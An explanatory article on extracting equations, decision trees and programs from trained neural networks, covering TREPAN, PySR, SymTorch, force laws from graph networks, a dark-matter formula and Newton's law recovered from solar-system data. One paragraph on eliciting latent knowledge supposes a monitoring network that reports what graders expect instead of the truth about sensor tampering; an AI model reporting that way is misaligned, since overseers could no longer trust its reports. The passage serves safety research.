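# Extracting equations, decision trees and programs from trained neural networks

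## What it means to extract an equation or a program from a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which a training procedure tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network may predict very well, but nobody can look at the weights and tell which rule they implement. Symbolic distillation is a family of methods for recovering such a rule. A researcher takes the trained network (the teacher network) and fits to it a formula, a decision tree or a short program (the extracted model) that does the same job.

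Suppose a network has learned, from recordings of moving bodies, to predict how hard one body pulls on another. It takes the mass m of the pulling body and the distance r between the two, and computes the pull with about a hundred thousand multiplications and additions. The extraction has succeeded if the expression 3m/r² gives nearly the same output for every mass and distance tried. A physicist can recognise this as an inverse-square law, apply it to other problems, and see that it is undefined at r = 0.

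The researcher fits the equation or program to the network's outputs rather than to the measurements used to train it. The researcher can therefore run the network on as many inputs as the fit requires, including inputs for which no measurement exists. But a faithful extraction also reproduces the network's errors.

### The whole network, one component, or the weights

The least intrusive kind of extraction uses only the inputs and outputs of the network as a whole. The classic example is TREPAN, an algorithm from the mid-1990s that Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It produces a decision tree, which is a flow chart of questions about the input. Each inner node holds a test (is the patient's heart rate above 150?), each branch is an outcome of the test, and each leaf is a final answer.

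TREPAN begins by replacing the labels in the training data with the network's own outputs. It then grows the tree one node at a time, each time expanding the node with the highest estimated gain. This estimate is the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those for which the tree's output still differs from the network's. Few training examples reach nodes deep in a tree, so ordinary tree-learning programs run short of data there. TREPAN generates more by creating random inputs that pass all the tests on the way to the node and labeling them with the network. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. A weakness of this method is that TREPAN draws each feature from its own distribution, so some generated inputs combine values that never occur together in real data.

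A researcher can fit a formula to just one part of a network. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software package of the same name that does this for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. The package wraps the chosen part, records what goes in and what comes out while the network runs on sample data, and fits one formula to each output. It can then replace the original part with the formulas. The package's documentation also lists a mode for whole models, which works on any function that a program can call.

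Searching for a whole formula quickly becomes impractical as the formula grows, so it helps to look inside the network and search for a formula for each part. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a relation of the form f(Σ g(xⱼ)), where g applies to each of a hundred objects and f to the sum. If each function has a billion candidate expressions, a search for the whole relation has to cover 10¹⁸ pairs. If a network has already learned f and g in separate parts, two searches of a billion each are enough. However, Tan and colleagues warn that without a suitable inductive bias (an assumption built into a model or its training that makes some solutions easier to learn than others), a network may spread one function over several parts, leaving no single part with a formula worth finding.

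The most intrusive kind of extraction translates the network's internal parts, turning weights into rules or internal states into the variables of a program. Several algorithms published between 1988 and 1993 partly did this by approximating every hidden unit as an on-off switch and writing down conjunctions of conditions as rules. Craven and Shavlik report that the rule sets from this kind of algorithm were typically far too complex for anyone to understand. Translation is attractive because, if correct, it shows how the network arrives at its outputs, while a tree or formula that merely matches those outputs may compute them differently.

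Extraction is easy to confuse with distillation and with methods that score the importance of inputs. In most of machine learning, "distillation" means training a small network to copy the outputs of a large one, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Extraction also copies a network's outputs, but distillation produces another set of weights, in a form no easier to read than the original. Among the scoring methods, SHAP assigns an importance score to each input, while LIME perturbs the input around one chosen point and fits a straight-line approximation there. For the pull between two bodies with m = 1, a straight-line fit would find a slope with respect to distance of about −6 at r = 1 and about −0.75 at r = 2. Each slope is correct near its own point, but you need the formula to see that both come from one inverse-square law.

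### Graph networks, policies and state machines

The appropriate form for an extracted model depends on what the network does. A graph neural network represents objects as nodes and uses a function φₑ to compute a message, a short list of numbers, for each pair of connected nodes. It adds up the messages that arrive at a node and passes the sum, along with the node's own properties, to a second function φᵥ, which produces the output for that node. If vᵢ stands for the properties of object i, the output is φᵥ(vᵢ, Σⱼ φₑ(vᵢ, vⱼ)). Cranmer and colleagues point out that this closely resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the messages correspond to forces, their sum is the net force, and φᵥ divides by the mass. Since φₑ and φᵥ are separate small networks, it is convenient to fit a formula to each.

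A policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. It might map a board position to a move, or a car's speed and position in its lane to a turn of the steering wheel. Much of a policy consists of choosing between cases, so decision trees and programs with if-then branches suit it better than a single equation.

Recurrent networks process a sequence one item at a time and keep a vector of numbers as memory. Their natural counterpart is the finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and incoming symbol. For example, a machine with two states can track whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. The hard part of extracting such a machine is deciding which of the network's many memory vectors represent the same state.

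### How symbolic regression finds a formula

The standard tool for extracting formulas is symbolic regression, which searches for short mathematical expressions that fit given inputs and outputs. It has to find the form of the equation as well as the coefficients, whereas ordinary regression starts from a known form, such as a straight line, and finds only the coefficients. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes how PySR works, an open-source program that SymTorch also relies on.

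PySR stores each expression as a tree, with variables and constants at the leaves and operators at the inner nodes. With r² written as r × r, the formula 3m/r² is a tree of seven nodes: a multiplication, the constant 3, a division, m, a second multiplication, and r twice. By default, a formula's complexity is its number of nodes. The user chooses the operators before the search, and a search limited to arithmetic will not find a law that needs a sine.

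The search imitates natural selection. It starts with several separate populations of small random expressions, then repeats the following cycle many times.

1. PySR draws a random handful of expressions from a population and compares their errors. The best of them usually wins this tournament, though not always, which keeps some variety in the population.
2. It copies the winner and mutates the copy: it replaces a plus with a times, nudges a constant, inserts a node or cuts off a branch. Now and then it takes two winners instead and swaps branches between their trees, an operation that goes by the name of crossover.
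3. The new expression takes the place of the oldest member of the population. Removing the oldest and not the worst stops the population from settling too early on one kind of formula.
4. After a long run of such steps, PySR simplifies the expressions algebraically (x + x + x becomes 3x) and fits their constants with a conventional numerical optimiser.
5. Some expressions migrate to other populations, and the cycle starts again.

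Fitting the constants separately helps a great deal, because random mutation may well find the form m/r² but would need many lucky changes to reach a coefficient of 2.97. Cranmer also explains that expressions are simplified only occasionally because simplification can remove useful intermediate steps. For example, x·x − x·x equals zero and would be deleted, but it is one mutation away from x·x − x·y, which may fit the data well.

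PySR has two further ways of keeping short formulas in the search. It penalises expressions whose complexity is already common in the population, so that it keeps working on both simple and complicated candidates. It also records the most accurate expression found so far at each complexity. Removing every expression from that record that is no more accurate than a simpler one leaves the Pareto front. None of this guarantees finding the best possible formula, because the underlying problem is NP-hard even with few variables, so no known method solves it efficiently in general.

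### Choosing one formula from the front

A Pareto front may hold a dozen formulas, and somebody has to pick. The usual rule looks for the point where a little extra complexity buys the largest improvement. With the candidates in order of complexity, C for complexity and E for error, the score of candidate j is

score = (ln Eⱼ₋₁ − ln Eⱼ) / (Cⱼ − Cⱼ₋₁)

and the candidate with the highest score wins. The logarithm makes the rule a matter of proportions: halving the error counts for as much at 0.02 as at 1. Here is how it works out for four invented candidates for the pull between two bodies.

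| Candidate | Complexity | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 0.9m | 3 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 3m/r² | 7 | 0.020 | 0.92 |
| 3m/r² + 0.01r | 11 | 0.016 | 0.06 |

Going from 0.9m to 3m/r² adds four nodes and divides the error by 40, so 3m/r² scores ln(40)/4 ≈ 0.92. The last candidate adds another four nodes but reduces the error by only a fifth, so its score is 0.06. The rule therefore selects 3m/r² and drops the small extra term, which probably reflects some quirk of the network.

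Cranmer and colleagues found that this score was the best at recovering the right equation in a variety of tests. It is a rule of thumb, though, and the result depends on which formulas it is applied to. According to PySR's *API Reference*, the program by default applies the score only to formulas whose error is within 1.5 times that of the most accurate candidate. In the table above, the limit is 0.024, and 3m/r² passes. If the longest formula had reached an error of 0.010, the limit would have been 0.015, and PySR would have returned the long formula.

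Cranmer and colleagues list all the candidate formulas for one component of a network trained on simulated bodies that attract one another by an inverse-square law. A formula of complexity 12 scores 0.435 and one of complexity 20 scores 0.416, calculated from the published errors. Both have the right dependence on distance, but the shorter one omits the displacement along the x axis, and its error is almost nine times as large (160 against 18). The shorter formula is narrowly selected if the score is used alone, but the longer, better one is selected by a wide margin when PySR's filter is applied.

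### Fidelity, accuracy and readability

Fidelity is how closely the extracted model reproduces the teacher network's outputs on a stated set of inputs. Accuracy is how closely a model matches the truth, or the data that stand in for it. If a network gets eight of ten test cases right, a tree that copies all ten of its answers has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 80%. A tree that gets all ten cases right has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 80%, because it differs from the network on the two cases the network got wrong. The second tree is better for making predictions, but finding out what is wrong with the network requires the first, which reproduces the network's errors.

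Real extractions show the same thing. One of Craven and Shavlik's four data sets concerns promoters, stretches of DNA that mark where the copying of a gene starts. The network classified 90.6% of the test cases correctly and TREPAN's tree 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7%. Each case has only two possible answers, so one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. The figures therefore imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the cases. Fidelity on the other three data sets ranged from 92.4% to 95.9%. Such figures hold only for inputs like those in the test.

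Readability is harder to define. A model is readable if a person can follow and check its rules. The review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) requires that the path from input to output be succinctly traceable by logic or mathematics, and it counts equations as meeting this requirement. That seems too generous, since an equation can run to several pages. Craven and Shavlik thought comprehensibility was problematic to measure, so they used tree size as a substitute. For recognising the protein-coding parts of DNA, their TREPAN trees had 10 inner nodes on average, against 155 for C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. A single test in a TREPAN tree can combine several conditions, so the gap is smaller when one counts the symbols in the tests, with 36 for TREPAN against 155 for C4.5.

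Size is only a substitute for readability. Cranmer remarks that a formula containing a dilogarithm (a special function common in particle physics) may look ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids. PySR therefore lets users set the complexity of each operator. Readability can also conflict with fidelity. A tree with a separate leaf for every possible input would match the network perfectly but be too large to read.

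### Why anyone wants to read a network

Craven and Shavlik gave two reasons for extracting a readable model from a network, and both still hold. People who rely on a system need to understand how it makes decisions, and the network may have found relationships in the data that nobody had noticed. Extraction can also keep people from crediting a network with a discovery when it has learned something already known. In a study listed on PySR's *Research* page, Mengel and colleagues fitted a formula to a deep network trained to subtract background from jets, the sprays of particles produced when heavy nuclei collide. They found that the network did roughly the same thing as a known method based on the number of particles in the jet.

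AI safety researchers also want to extract what a network has learned when nobody can check the answer, a harder problem they call eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose a network monitors an industrial plant and its internal states carry the information that somebody has tampered with a sensor, but the operators can't check this themselves. They could train the network to report tampering, but training can only reward reports that look right to the graders, so a network that produces what they expect earns the same reward as one that produces the truth. An extracted formula or program might get around this, because people could inspect the rule and test its consequences instead of relying on the network's reports. This requires that what the network has learned fit into something short enough to read, which is far from certain for large systems.

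### From rule extraction to general tools

The search for formulas by computer goes back to the 1970s and 1980s, when BACON, a program that used hand-made heuristics, found simple physical laws in idealised data. Extraction from networks began separately. The earliest example that Craven and Shavlik cite is Saito and Nakano's 1988 work on medical diagnosis. More rule-extraction algorithms followed in the early 1990s, many of which worked only with a particular type of network or training method. TREPAN, the main contribution of Craven's doctoral thesis (1996), did not have this restriction. The two lines of work were combined around 2020, when Cranmer and colleagues used Eureqa, a proprietary symbolic regression program, to fit equations to the parts of graph neural networks. PySR, the open-source alternative, came out in the same year. By 2026 SymTorch had packaged the procedure for PyTorch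 networks in general and had been demonstrated on problems ranging from force laws to language models, though Tan and colleagues still call the approach underexplored.

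## Force laws and a dark-matter formula from graph neural networks

In 2020, Cranmer and colleagues fitted formulas to the parts of graph neural networks and then replaced those parts with the formulas. The network only approximates the data and the formulas only approximate the network, so errors accumulate. They therefore kept the form of the formulas but refitted the constants directly to the data. They tried this first on simulated bodies that obeyed force laws the researchers had chosen, and then on a cosmological simulation where nobody knew the right formula.

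### The edge, node and global functions

A graph network has an edge function φₑ, which computes the messages, and a node function φᵥ, which turns their sum into an output. It can also have a global function φᵤ, which combines the results for all objects into one property of the whole system, such as its total energy. In the force experiments, φₑ and φᵥ were ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 300 units each. These experiments didn't need φᵤ because the output was an acceleration for each body.

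The training data came from simulations of four or eight bodies in two or three dimensions. The forces included spring forces, electric forces, and attractions that fall off as 1/r or 1/r². For each snapshot, the network received the positions, velocities, masses and charges of all the bodies and was trained to predict their accelerations. It was not given the forces between pairs of bodies.

### Why messages should turn into forces

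We can argue briefly that the messages should nevertheless end up as forces, at least up to a change of coordinates. We ignore mass, so φᵥ outputs the net force on a body, and assume the network predicts perfectly for any number of bodies. We then consider a body with two neighbours, which exert forces F₁ and F₂ on it and send it messages e₁ and e₂.

1. With only the first neighbour present, φᵥ(e₁) = F₁. With only the second, φᵥ(e₂) = F₂.
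2. With both present, the network adds the messages and nature adds the forces, so φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = F₁ + F₂.
3. Together these give φᵥ(e₁ + e₂) = φᵥ(e₁) + φᵥ(e₂).

A continuous function with this property is linear, so φᵥ multiplies the summed message by a fixed matrix A. If a message has as many components as a force (two in a plane, three in space), A must have an inverse, since otherwise φᵥ could not produce some forces. Then e = A⁻¹F, and each component of the message is a weighted sum of the components of the true force. The weights remain undetermined, because the edge function can rotate or stretch the forces in any way as long as φᵥ undoes it.

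The argument fails when messages are longer than they need to be. With 100 components in a two-dimensional problem, A has 98 independent directions in which a message can change without affecting the output, so the individual components need not resemble forces. The assumption about "any number of bodies" can also fail, because the training data contain a fixed number. Cranmer, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks*, describe how a network could then "cheat", with φₑ copying the properties of each neighbour into the message and φᵥ working out the forces from the copies. They trained networks with different message lengths on a three-dimensional 1/r² force, then tested them with more bodies. The error rose steeply for networks with more than three message components, while those with two or three performed much better.

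### Three ways to keep messages short

The simplest remedy is a bottleneck, which gives the message exactly as many components as the space has dimensions. This requires knowing the right number in advance.

The other two remedies start with 100 components and make it costly to use them. An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of all message components to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction error + 0.01 × (average over all pairs of Σ |component|)

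A component that doesn't improve the prediction still adds to the loss, so training pushes it towards zero. The KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, treats each component as a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean and variance are computed by φₑ. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1, and positive otherwise. A component that stays at these default values carries no information.

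To test whether the remedies worked, Cranmer and colleagues took the two or three message components that varied most in each network and fitted each one with a weighted sum of the true force components. The table gives the R² of these fits, where 1 means the weighted sums reproduce the messages perfectly and 0 means they explain none of the variation. A tick means symbolic regression then recovered the force law.

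| Force | Standard | Bottleneck | L1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, 2D | 0.016 | 0.947 ✓ | 0.004 | 0.185 |
| Charges, 3D | 0.013 | 0.980 ✓ | 0.002 | 0.425 |
| 1/r, 2D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.796 ✓ |
| 1/r, 3D | 0.000 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.332 ✓ |
| 1/r², 2D | 0.004 | 0.993 ✓ | 0.990 ✓ | 0.770 |
| 1/r², 3D | 0.002 | 0.994 ✓ | 0.977 ✓ | 0.214 |
| Springs, 2D | 0.032 | 1.000 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.883 ✓ |
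| Springs, 3D | 0.036 | 0.995 ✓ | 1.000 ✓ | 0.214 ✓ |

The standard networks, with 100 components and no penalty, failed in every case, although they predicted about as well as the others. On springs in two dimensions, the standard network had a prediction error of 0.047 and an R² of 0.032, while the bottleneck network had an error of 0.046 and an R² of 1.000. So a low prediction error doesn't indicate whether the messages are readable.

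The L1 networks' messages match the forces almost perfectly for springs and for both power laws, but not at all for charges. Yet on charges in three dimensions, the L1 network had the lowest prediction error of all the networks (0.94, against 0.99 for the bottleneck). Cranmer and colleagues do not explain why the messages fail to match the forces for charges, and they decline to make general claims about when extraction will succeed.

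I would not rely much on any single tick in the KL column. The network for springs in three dimensions has one, but Cranmer and colleagues also list this case among their failures, with the formula 0.57Δy + 0.32Δz, which omits the spring's natural length. They used Eureqa for the examples and PySR for the table.

### From a message to a force law

The formula for springs in two dimensions shows what a successful extraction looks like. Two bodies joined by a spring of natural length 1 have the potential energy (r − 1)². If Δx and Δy are the displacements from the receiving body to the other one, the force on the receiving body is

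Fₓ = 2Δx(1 − 1/r), Fᵧ = 2Δy(1 − 1/r)

From the L1 network, Cranmer and colleagues extracted this formula for the most important message component:

φ₁ = 1.36Δy + 0.60Δx − (0.60Δx + 1.37Δy)/r − 0.0025

It doesn't look much like a spring. But 1.36 and 1.37 are nearly equal, and treating them as the same number lets us collect the terms:

φ₁ ≈ (0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r) − 0.0025 = 0.30Fₓ + 0.68Fᵧ − 0.0025

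This is a weighted sum of the two force components plus a negligible constant, as expected from the linearity argument. The formula also gives the spring's natural length, r = 1, where the factor 1 − 1/r changes sign.

Cranmer and colleagues made the search easier by supplying the displacements and the distance r, whereas the network had received only raw coordinates. They also fitted only one message component per network, and a single weighted sum of a force's components does not determine the force in two or three dimensions.

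For the 1/r² force in three dimensions, the bottleneck network gave (0.021Δx − 0.077Δy)m₂/r³. The distance dependence is right, since a displacement divided by r³ has a magnitude of 1/r². But the true force is proportional to both masses, and m₁, the mass of the receiving body, is missing. Tan and colleagues explain that the network has to output an acceleration, which is the force divided by m₁, and that either φᵥ or φₑ can do the division. If φₑ does it, m₁ cancels and the messages are accelerations. Both arrangements predict equally well, so training doesn't favour the one in which the messages are forces.

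A variant of the network computes the total energy as a sum of one term for each body and one for each pair, then obtains the accelerations from the derivatives of that sum. Since an energy is a single number, the message has only one component and needs no penalty. For charges, where the L1 penalty had failed, this variant gave a pair energy of 0.0019q₁q₂/r, which is the correct form. The full formula has a few more terms, but they do not depend on position and so do not affect the motion. Although the energy network found the correct formula, its prediction error on charges in three dimensions was 3.5, nearly four times that of the L1 network.

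### What the search would cost without the network

Searching jointly for two functions with a billion candidates each takes up to 10¹⁸ trials, or about 32,000 years at a million trials per second. If a network has learned the functions in separate parts, each can be searched for on its own, which reduces the total to 2 × 10⁹ trials, or about 33 minutes.

A genetic search does not try every candidate, so these figures only indicate the scale of the problem. But Cranmer and colleagues also tested such a search by giving Eureqa the raw data for six bodies under a 1/r² force and asking for the acceleration of body 2 in the x direction. The search converged on a formula that fitted the data poorly. It contained coordinates of bodies 1, 4 and 6 but no mass and no coordinate of body 2. This result rules out a plain search on raw data, but not direct searches that build in more structure, which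 are a rival to extraction.

The saving also depends on the network dividing the problem in the right place. In these experiments, the researchers knew that pairwise forces add up, so they chose a network that sums pairwise messages.

### A formula for dark matter

The cosmological test was to predict the overdensity δ of halos, clumps of dark matter whose gravity draws in the ordinary matter that forms galaxies. A halo's overdensity is the fraction by which the density of matter around it exceeds the average. The data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos. Cranmer and colleagues connected all halos within about 150 million light years of each other, which gave about 30 million directed links, and trained a network with the L1 penalty.

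Of the 100 message components, 99 barely varied at all, with standard deviations below 10⁻⁸, against about 10⁻² for the remaining one. The network had therefore reduced the influence of each neighbour to a single number. Fitting formulas to φₑ and φᵥ and combining them gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), with eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ dᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where M is the mass of a halo, dᵢⱼ is the distance between two halos, and C₁ to C₇ are fitted constants. The sum eᵢ adds up the neighbours, giving more weight to heavy and nearby ones.

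Cranmer and colleagues compared the extracted formula with a hand-designed one that adds up the mass within 20 distance units (about 60 million light years) and combines it with the halo's own mass. The extracted formula had a mean error of 0.0882, 27% lower than the hand-designed formula's 0.121. Predicting the same value for every halo gave an error of 0.421. The hand-designed formula is a fairly weak baseline, though, because it has three fitted constants to the extracted formula's seven, and the researchers picked its radius themselves.

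With the published constants, the sum in the new formula also works much like the hand-designed one, but with a softened edge instead of a sharp cut-off. Cranmer and colleagues describe a neighbour's influence as falling with distance, but the exponent C₇ is about 20, so the fall is very abrupt. Compared with the distance at which a neighbour has half its full weight, a neighbour 10% closer still has about 90% of the full weight, and one 10% further away has only 13%. A reader can work this out from the formula in a few minutes but could hardly do so from the network's weights.

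A second extraction, which used no masses, gave a similar formula with the relative speed of two halos in place of the neighbour's mass. This makes sense physically, because heavier halos accelerate their surroundings more. The new formula's error was 0.120, about the same as the error of the hand-designed formula, which does use masses.

### The test on dense halos

Cranmer and colleagues then tested whether the formula would predict unfamiliar data more accurately than the network. They removed the 20% of halos with an overdensity above 1 and repeated the whole procedure on the rest. This produced a formula of the same form, with constants fitted without the dense halos.

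| | Error on the training halos | Error on the dense halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

On the training halos, the formula's error was 28% higher than the network's, so the extraction had lost some real information. On the dense halos, the network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by only a tenth. A likely reason is that networks of this type compute functions made of many straight pieces, and beyond the training data they extend the last piece in a straight line.

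This is good evidence that an extracted formula can outperform its teacher network out of distribution, but it comes from one simulation, one network and one way of dividing the data, so it is weak evidence that extracted formulas usually do. A formula extrapolates well only if its form remains correct in the new region, and a short formula with the wrong form can fail there as badly as any network. The researchers had also found the same form earlier using the full data, including the dense halos, so they may not have chosen among the second run's candidates entirely blind.

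### Matter density from halos and galaxies

In *A universal equation to predict Ω_m from halo and galaxy catalogues*, Shao, de Santi and colleagues (2023) later looked for a formula for Ω_m, the share of the universe's energy density that consists of matter. Their network received the positions and speeds of the halos in a simulated region. An earlier, larger network had estimated Ω_m with an error of about 5.6%. To make it feasible to extract formulas, they cut the network down to a single round of messages and two hidden features per halo and per pair, which raised the error to about 6.4%. They then replaced the network's parts with five formulas, which raised the error to 6.7%.

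The last two figures measure accuracy against the true Ω_m, so they do not show that the formulas agree with the network case by case. Shao and colleagues deliberately departed from the network by rewriting the two edge formulas, for reasons of symmetry, to depend only on the difference between two halos' speeds. The rewritten formulas were more accurate than the ones PySR had found. A physicist can correct an extracted formula in this way, but the result is then partly the physicist's work. It is also not especially readable, as one of the node formulas takes the square root of a logarithm of a power whose exponent contains the summed messages.

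The network was trained only on dark matter halos, and it failed on galaxies from simulations that include gas and stars. The formulas reached an average error of about 9.4% on these galaxies, but only after two adjustments. Shao and colleagues excluded catalogues whose galaxy density fell outside the range of the training data, and they tuned one constant, which sets the scale of the speeds, separately for each set of simulations. Without this tuning, the formulas were also inaccurate on galaxies. The tuning relied on simulations with a known Ω_m, so applying the formulas to real galaxies requires another way to find the constant. Shao and colleagues only speculate that the formulas reflect a fundamental physical relation.

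### Numerical schemes and noisy data

Other researchers have used the division into edge and node functions to recover calculation procedures. A finite-volume scheme simulates processes such as the spread of heat by dividing space into cells and computing the flow between neighbouring cells, which suits a graph network. In *Automated discovery of finite volume schemes using Graph Neural Networks* (2025), symbolic regression on the trained network recovered the standard first-order scheme exactly. It recovered the same scheme when the network had trained only on the heat equation, without a known scheme to imitate.

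*Symbolic Graph Networks for Robust PDE Discovery from Noisy Sparse Data* (2026) applies PySR to the pairwise function of a graph network to find differential equations. The search involves only two nodes at a time, so it gets no harder when each point has more neighbours.

### Pruning in place of a bottleneck

Tan and colleagues, who also applied SymTorch to language models, repeated the force experiments in two dimensions and added pruning as a fourth way of shortening messages. Pruning starts with a long message and measures during training how much each component varies over about 10,000 examples. It switches off the components that vary least, a few at a time, and finishes 65% of the way through training. They describe pruning until the message matches the dimension of the system, which seems to require knowing the number of dimensions beforehand, although they present the method as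 a bottleneck that does not.

They fitted formulas to both message components for each of four forces, giving eight fits per type of network. Pruning and the bottleneck each gave the correct form in all eight, L1 in six, and the KL and standard networks in four each. Their standard for a correct form is generous. For springs, they count the standard network as successful even though both of its formulas contain only Δy and so give no information about the force in the x direction.

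The results also differ from those of 2020, which is a reason to be cautious about any single run. The standard networks failed on every force in 2020 but now succeeded on some components. The KL networks had yielded the 1/r law but not the 1/r² law, and this time the reverse happened. Only the bottleneck networks worked in every case in both studies.

### Solutions from physics-informed networks

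Tan and colleagues also extracted formulas from physics-informed networks, which are trained both to fit data and to satisfy a known differential equation, with a penalty in the loss for violating it. They trained one network each for the spread of heat along a rod, a travelling wave and a damped oscillator, using only ten data points per network. They then ran each network on 5,000 new inputs and fitted a formula to the outputs, so the teacher network supplied data that had not been measured.

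| System | True solution | Extracted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | sin(3.142x) · e^(−1.974t) | sin(3.144x) · e^(−1.981t) |
| Wave | sin(3.142x) · cos(2.105t) | sin(3.147x) · cos(2.105t) |
| Oscillator | 1.005 · e^(−2t) · cos(19.90t − 0.10) | e^(−2.000t) · cos(19.625t) |

The constant for how fast heat spreads was 0.2. The network estimated it as 0.196, and the extracted formula implies 0.201, which is slightly closer. The oscillator formula omits the shift of 0.10 inside the cosine, and its frequency is 1.4% too low. These two errors partly cancel because the lower frequency makes up for the missing shift early in the motion, when the swings are largest.

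These are solutions of known equations, so the experiment does not show that the method can discover a law. Choosing the formula was not a hard test either, because the code in SymTorch's *Physics-Informed Neural Network (PINN)*, a worked example from the package's documentation, selects the formula of complexity 13 in all three cases. The correct heat and wave solutions have that complexity, but a researcher with an unsolved problem would not know which complexity to select.

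### The Lorenz system

The Lorenz system consists of three equations whose solutions are chaotic, meaning that two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. Tan and colleagues simulated a single long path and randomly mixed its three variables into ten measurements. Their network compresses the ten measurements back to three numbers with a linear map, uses a small nonlinear network to compute how these change, then converts the result back to ten. They aimed to extract the nonlinear part.

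On the path used for training, the network had a mean squared error of 8.2, against 15.5 for the formulas. Adjusting the linear map to suit the formulas reduced their error to 12.5. The figures were almost the same on the test data, which came from a later stretch of the same path. On 200 new paths from random starting points, the formulas had a much lower average error than the network, with or without the adjustment. Tan and colleagues suspect that the network had learned piecemeal rules that suited the one path it trained on. As with the dense halos, the extracted model was more accurate than the network on unfamiliar data, despite being less accurate on familiar data.

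The formulas predicted new paths better than the network did, but they are not the Lorenz equations. Tan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the arbitrary coordinates the network learned and partly to its imperfect model of the dynamics. The coordinates can explain only some of the difference. Two of the three extracted formulas contain products of three variables. The Lorenz equations contain no products of more than two, and a linear change of coordinates cannot introduce any. The three-variable products must therefore come from errors in the network or in the fit.

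## Planetary orbits: Newton's law recovered from one network and not from another

Cranmer and colleagues recovered force laws from simulated bodies whose masses they had supplied to the network. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the same approach to the real solar system without supplying masses, and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a much larger network on simulated orbits. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but the force laws they extracted from it were meaningless. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the network's design and report that a few general changes make forces appear inside the network.

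Gravity follows the same inverse-square law in all three studies, so differences in the physics can't explain the different results. The dispute is about whether a network that predicts accurately must contain a compact law, and how to tell whether a network contains one.

### Thirty years of the solar system

Lemos and colleagues took their data from HORIZONS, a NASA service that provides ephemerides (tables of the positions of celestial bodies over time). NASA computes these positions with a model of gravity fitted to observations, so they are not raw telescope readings. The data covered 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and every moon heavier than 10¹⁸ kg. They ran from January 1980 to January 2013 in steps of 30 minutes. The team used the first 30 years for training and the last three for validation.

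The graph network's edge function computed an interaction for each of the 465 pairs of bodies, from which the network predicted every body's acceleration. Lemos and colleagues built four pieces of physics into it:

- **Translation symmetry.** The network received only the displacements between bodies, so moving the whole solar system would change nothing.
- **Rotation symmetry.** They rotated the data at random in every training step. This encourages the network to treat all directions alike but doesn't guarantee it. Without the rotations, the network could have picked up a bias from the flatness of the solar system.
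- **Newton's third law.** The network computed one interaction for each pair and applied it to the two bodies with opposite signs.
- **Newton's second law.** It added up the interactions on each body and divided the sum by a single number belonging to that body. Training adjusted these numbers along with the network's weights.

They also expressed distances and forces on logarithmic scales, because both vary enormously between a close moon and a distant planet.

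The two built-in laws of motion largely force the trainable numbers to act as masses, even though they were not labelled as masses. For two bodies with true masses m₁ and m₂ and trainable numbers v₁ and v₂, let e be the strength of the interaction the network computes between them.

1. The first body's true acceleration is Gm₂/r², where G is the gravitational constant, and the network outputs e/v₁. A perfect prediction requires e = v₁Gm₂/r².
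2. The second body's true acceleration is Gm₁/r². The third law makes the network use the same e again, so e = v₂Gm₁/r².
3. Setting the two expressions equal gives v₁/m₁ = v₂/m₂.

The ratio of trainable number to mass is therefore the same for all bodies. Lemos and colleagues fixed the Sun's number at 1, so the other numbers are masses in units of the Sun's mass. If the network could compute a separate interaction for each direction, it could compensate for any wrong value of v₁, and the trainable numbers would not measure mass.

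The argument assumes that the network predicts every pairwise force correctly, but the training data contain only total accelerations. A body's mass has no effect on its own acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others. The learned masses were off by about 9.1% on average, with the largest errors for bodies that hardly disturb anything else. Mercury and Venus, for example, have no moons, and small moons such as Phoebe and Nereid barely affect their planets.

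### From the edge function to Newton's law

For the symbolic regression, Lemos and colleagues drew 500 samples of the edge function. Each sample consisted of a random pair of bodies at a random moment outside the training data. PySR received the two learned masses, the displacement and its length r, and could combine them by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It tested more than a hundred million expressions, and the one with the highest score had the form

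F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement vector. This is Newton's inverse-square law in vector form. It includes the mass of the receiving body, which was missing from one of the formulas that Cranmer and colleagues extracted. Here the network always divides by that mass after the edge function, so the edge function has to output a force.

To compare the network with the formula, Lemos and colleagues computed rollouts, in which each predicted state becomes the starting point for the next prediction. The network's error on a single acceleration was about 0.2%, but errors accumulate over a year of 30-minute steps, about 17,500 in all. Its orbits stayed close to the true ones at first and drifted away after several months. The formula followed the true orbits more closely over the three validation years. Both used the same inaccurate learned masses, so the formula's advantage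 came from its cleaner form of the force.

They then replaced the network's edge function with the formula and retrained only the masses and the gravitational constant. The average mass error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and rollouts with the new masses were as good as those of Newtonian gravity with the correct masses. The network had made it possible to find the form of the law, but once the form was known, they could estimate the masses more accurately without the network.

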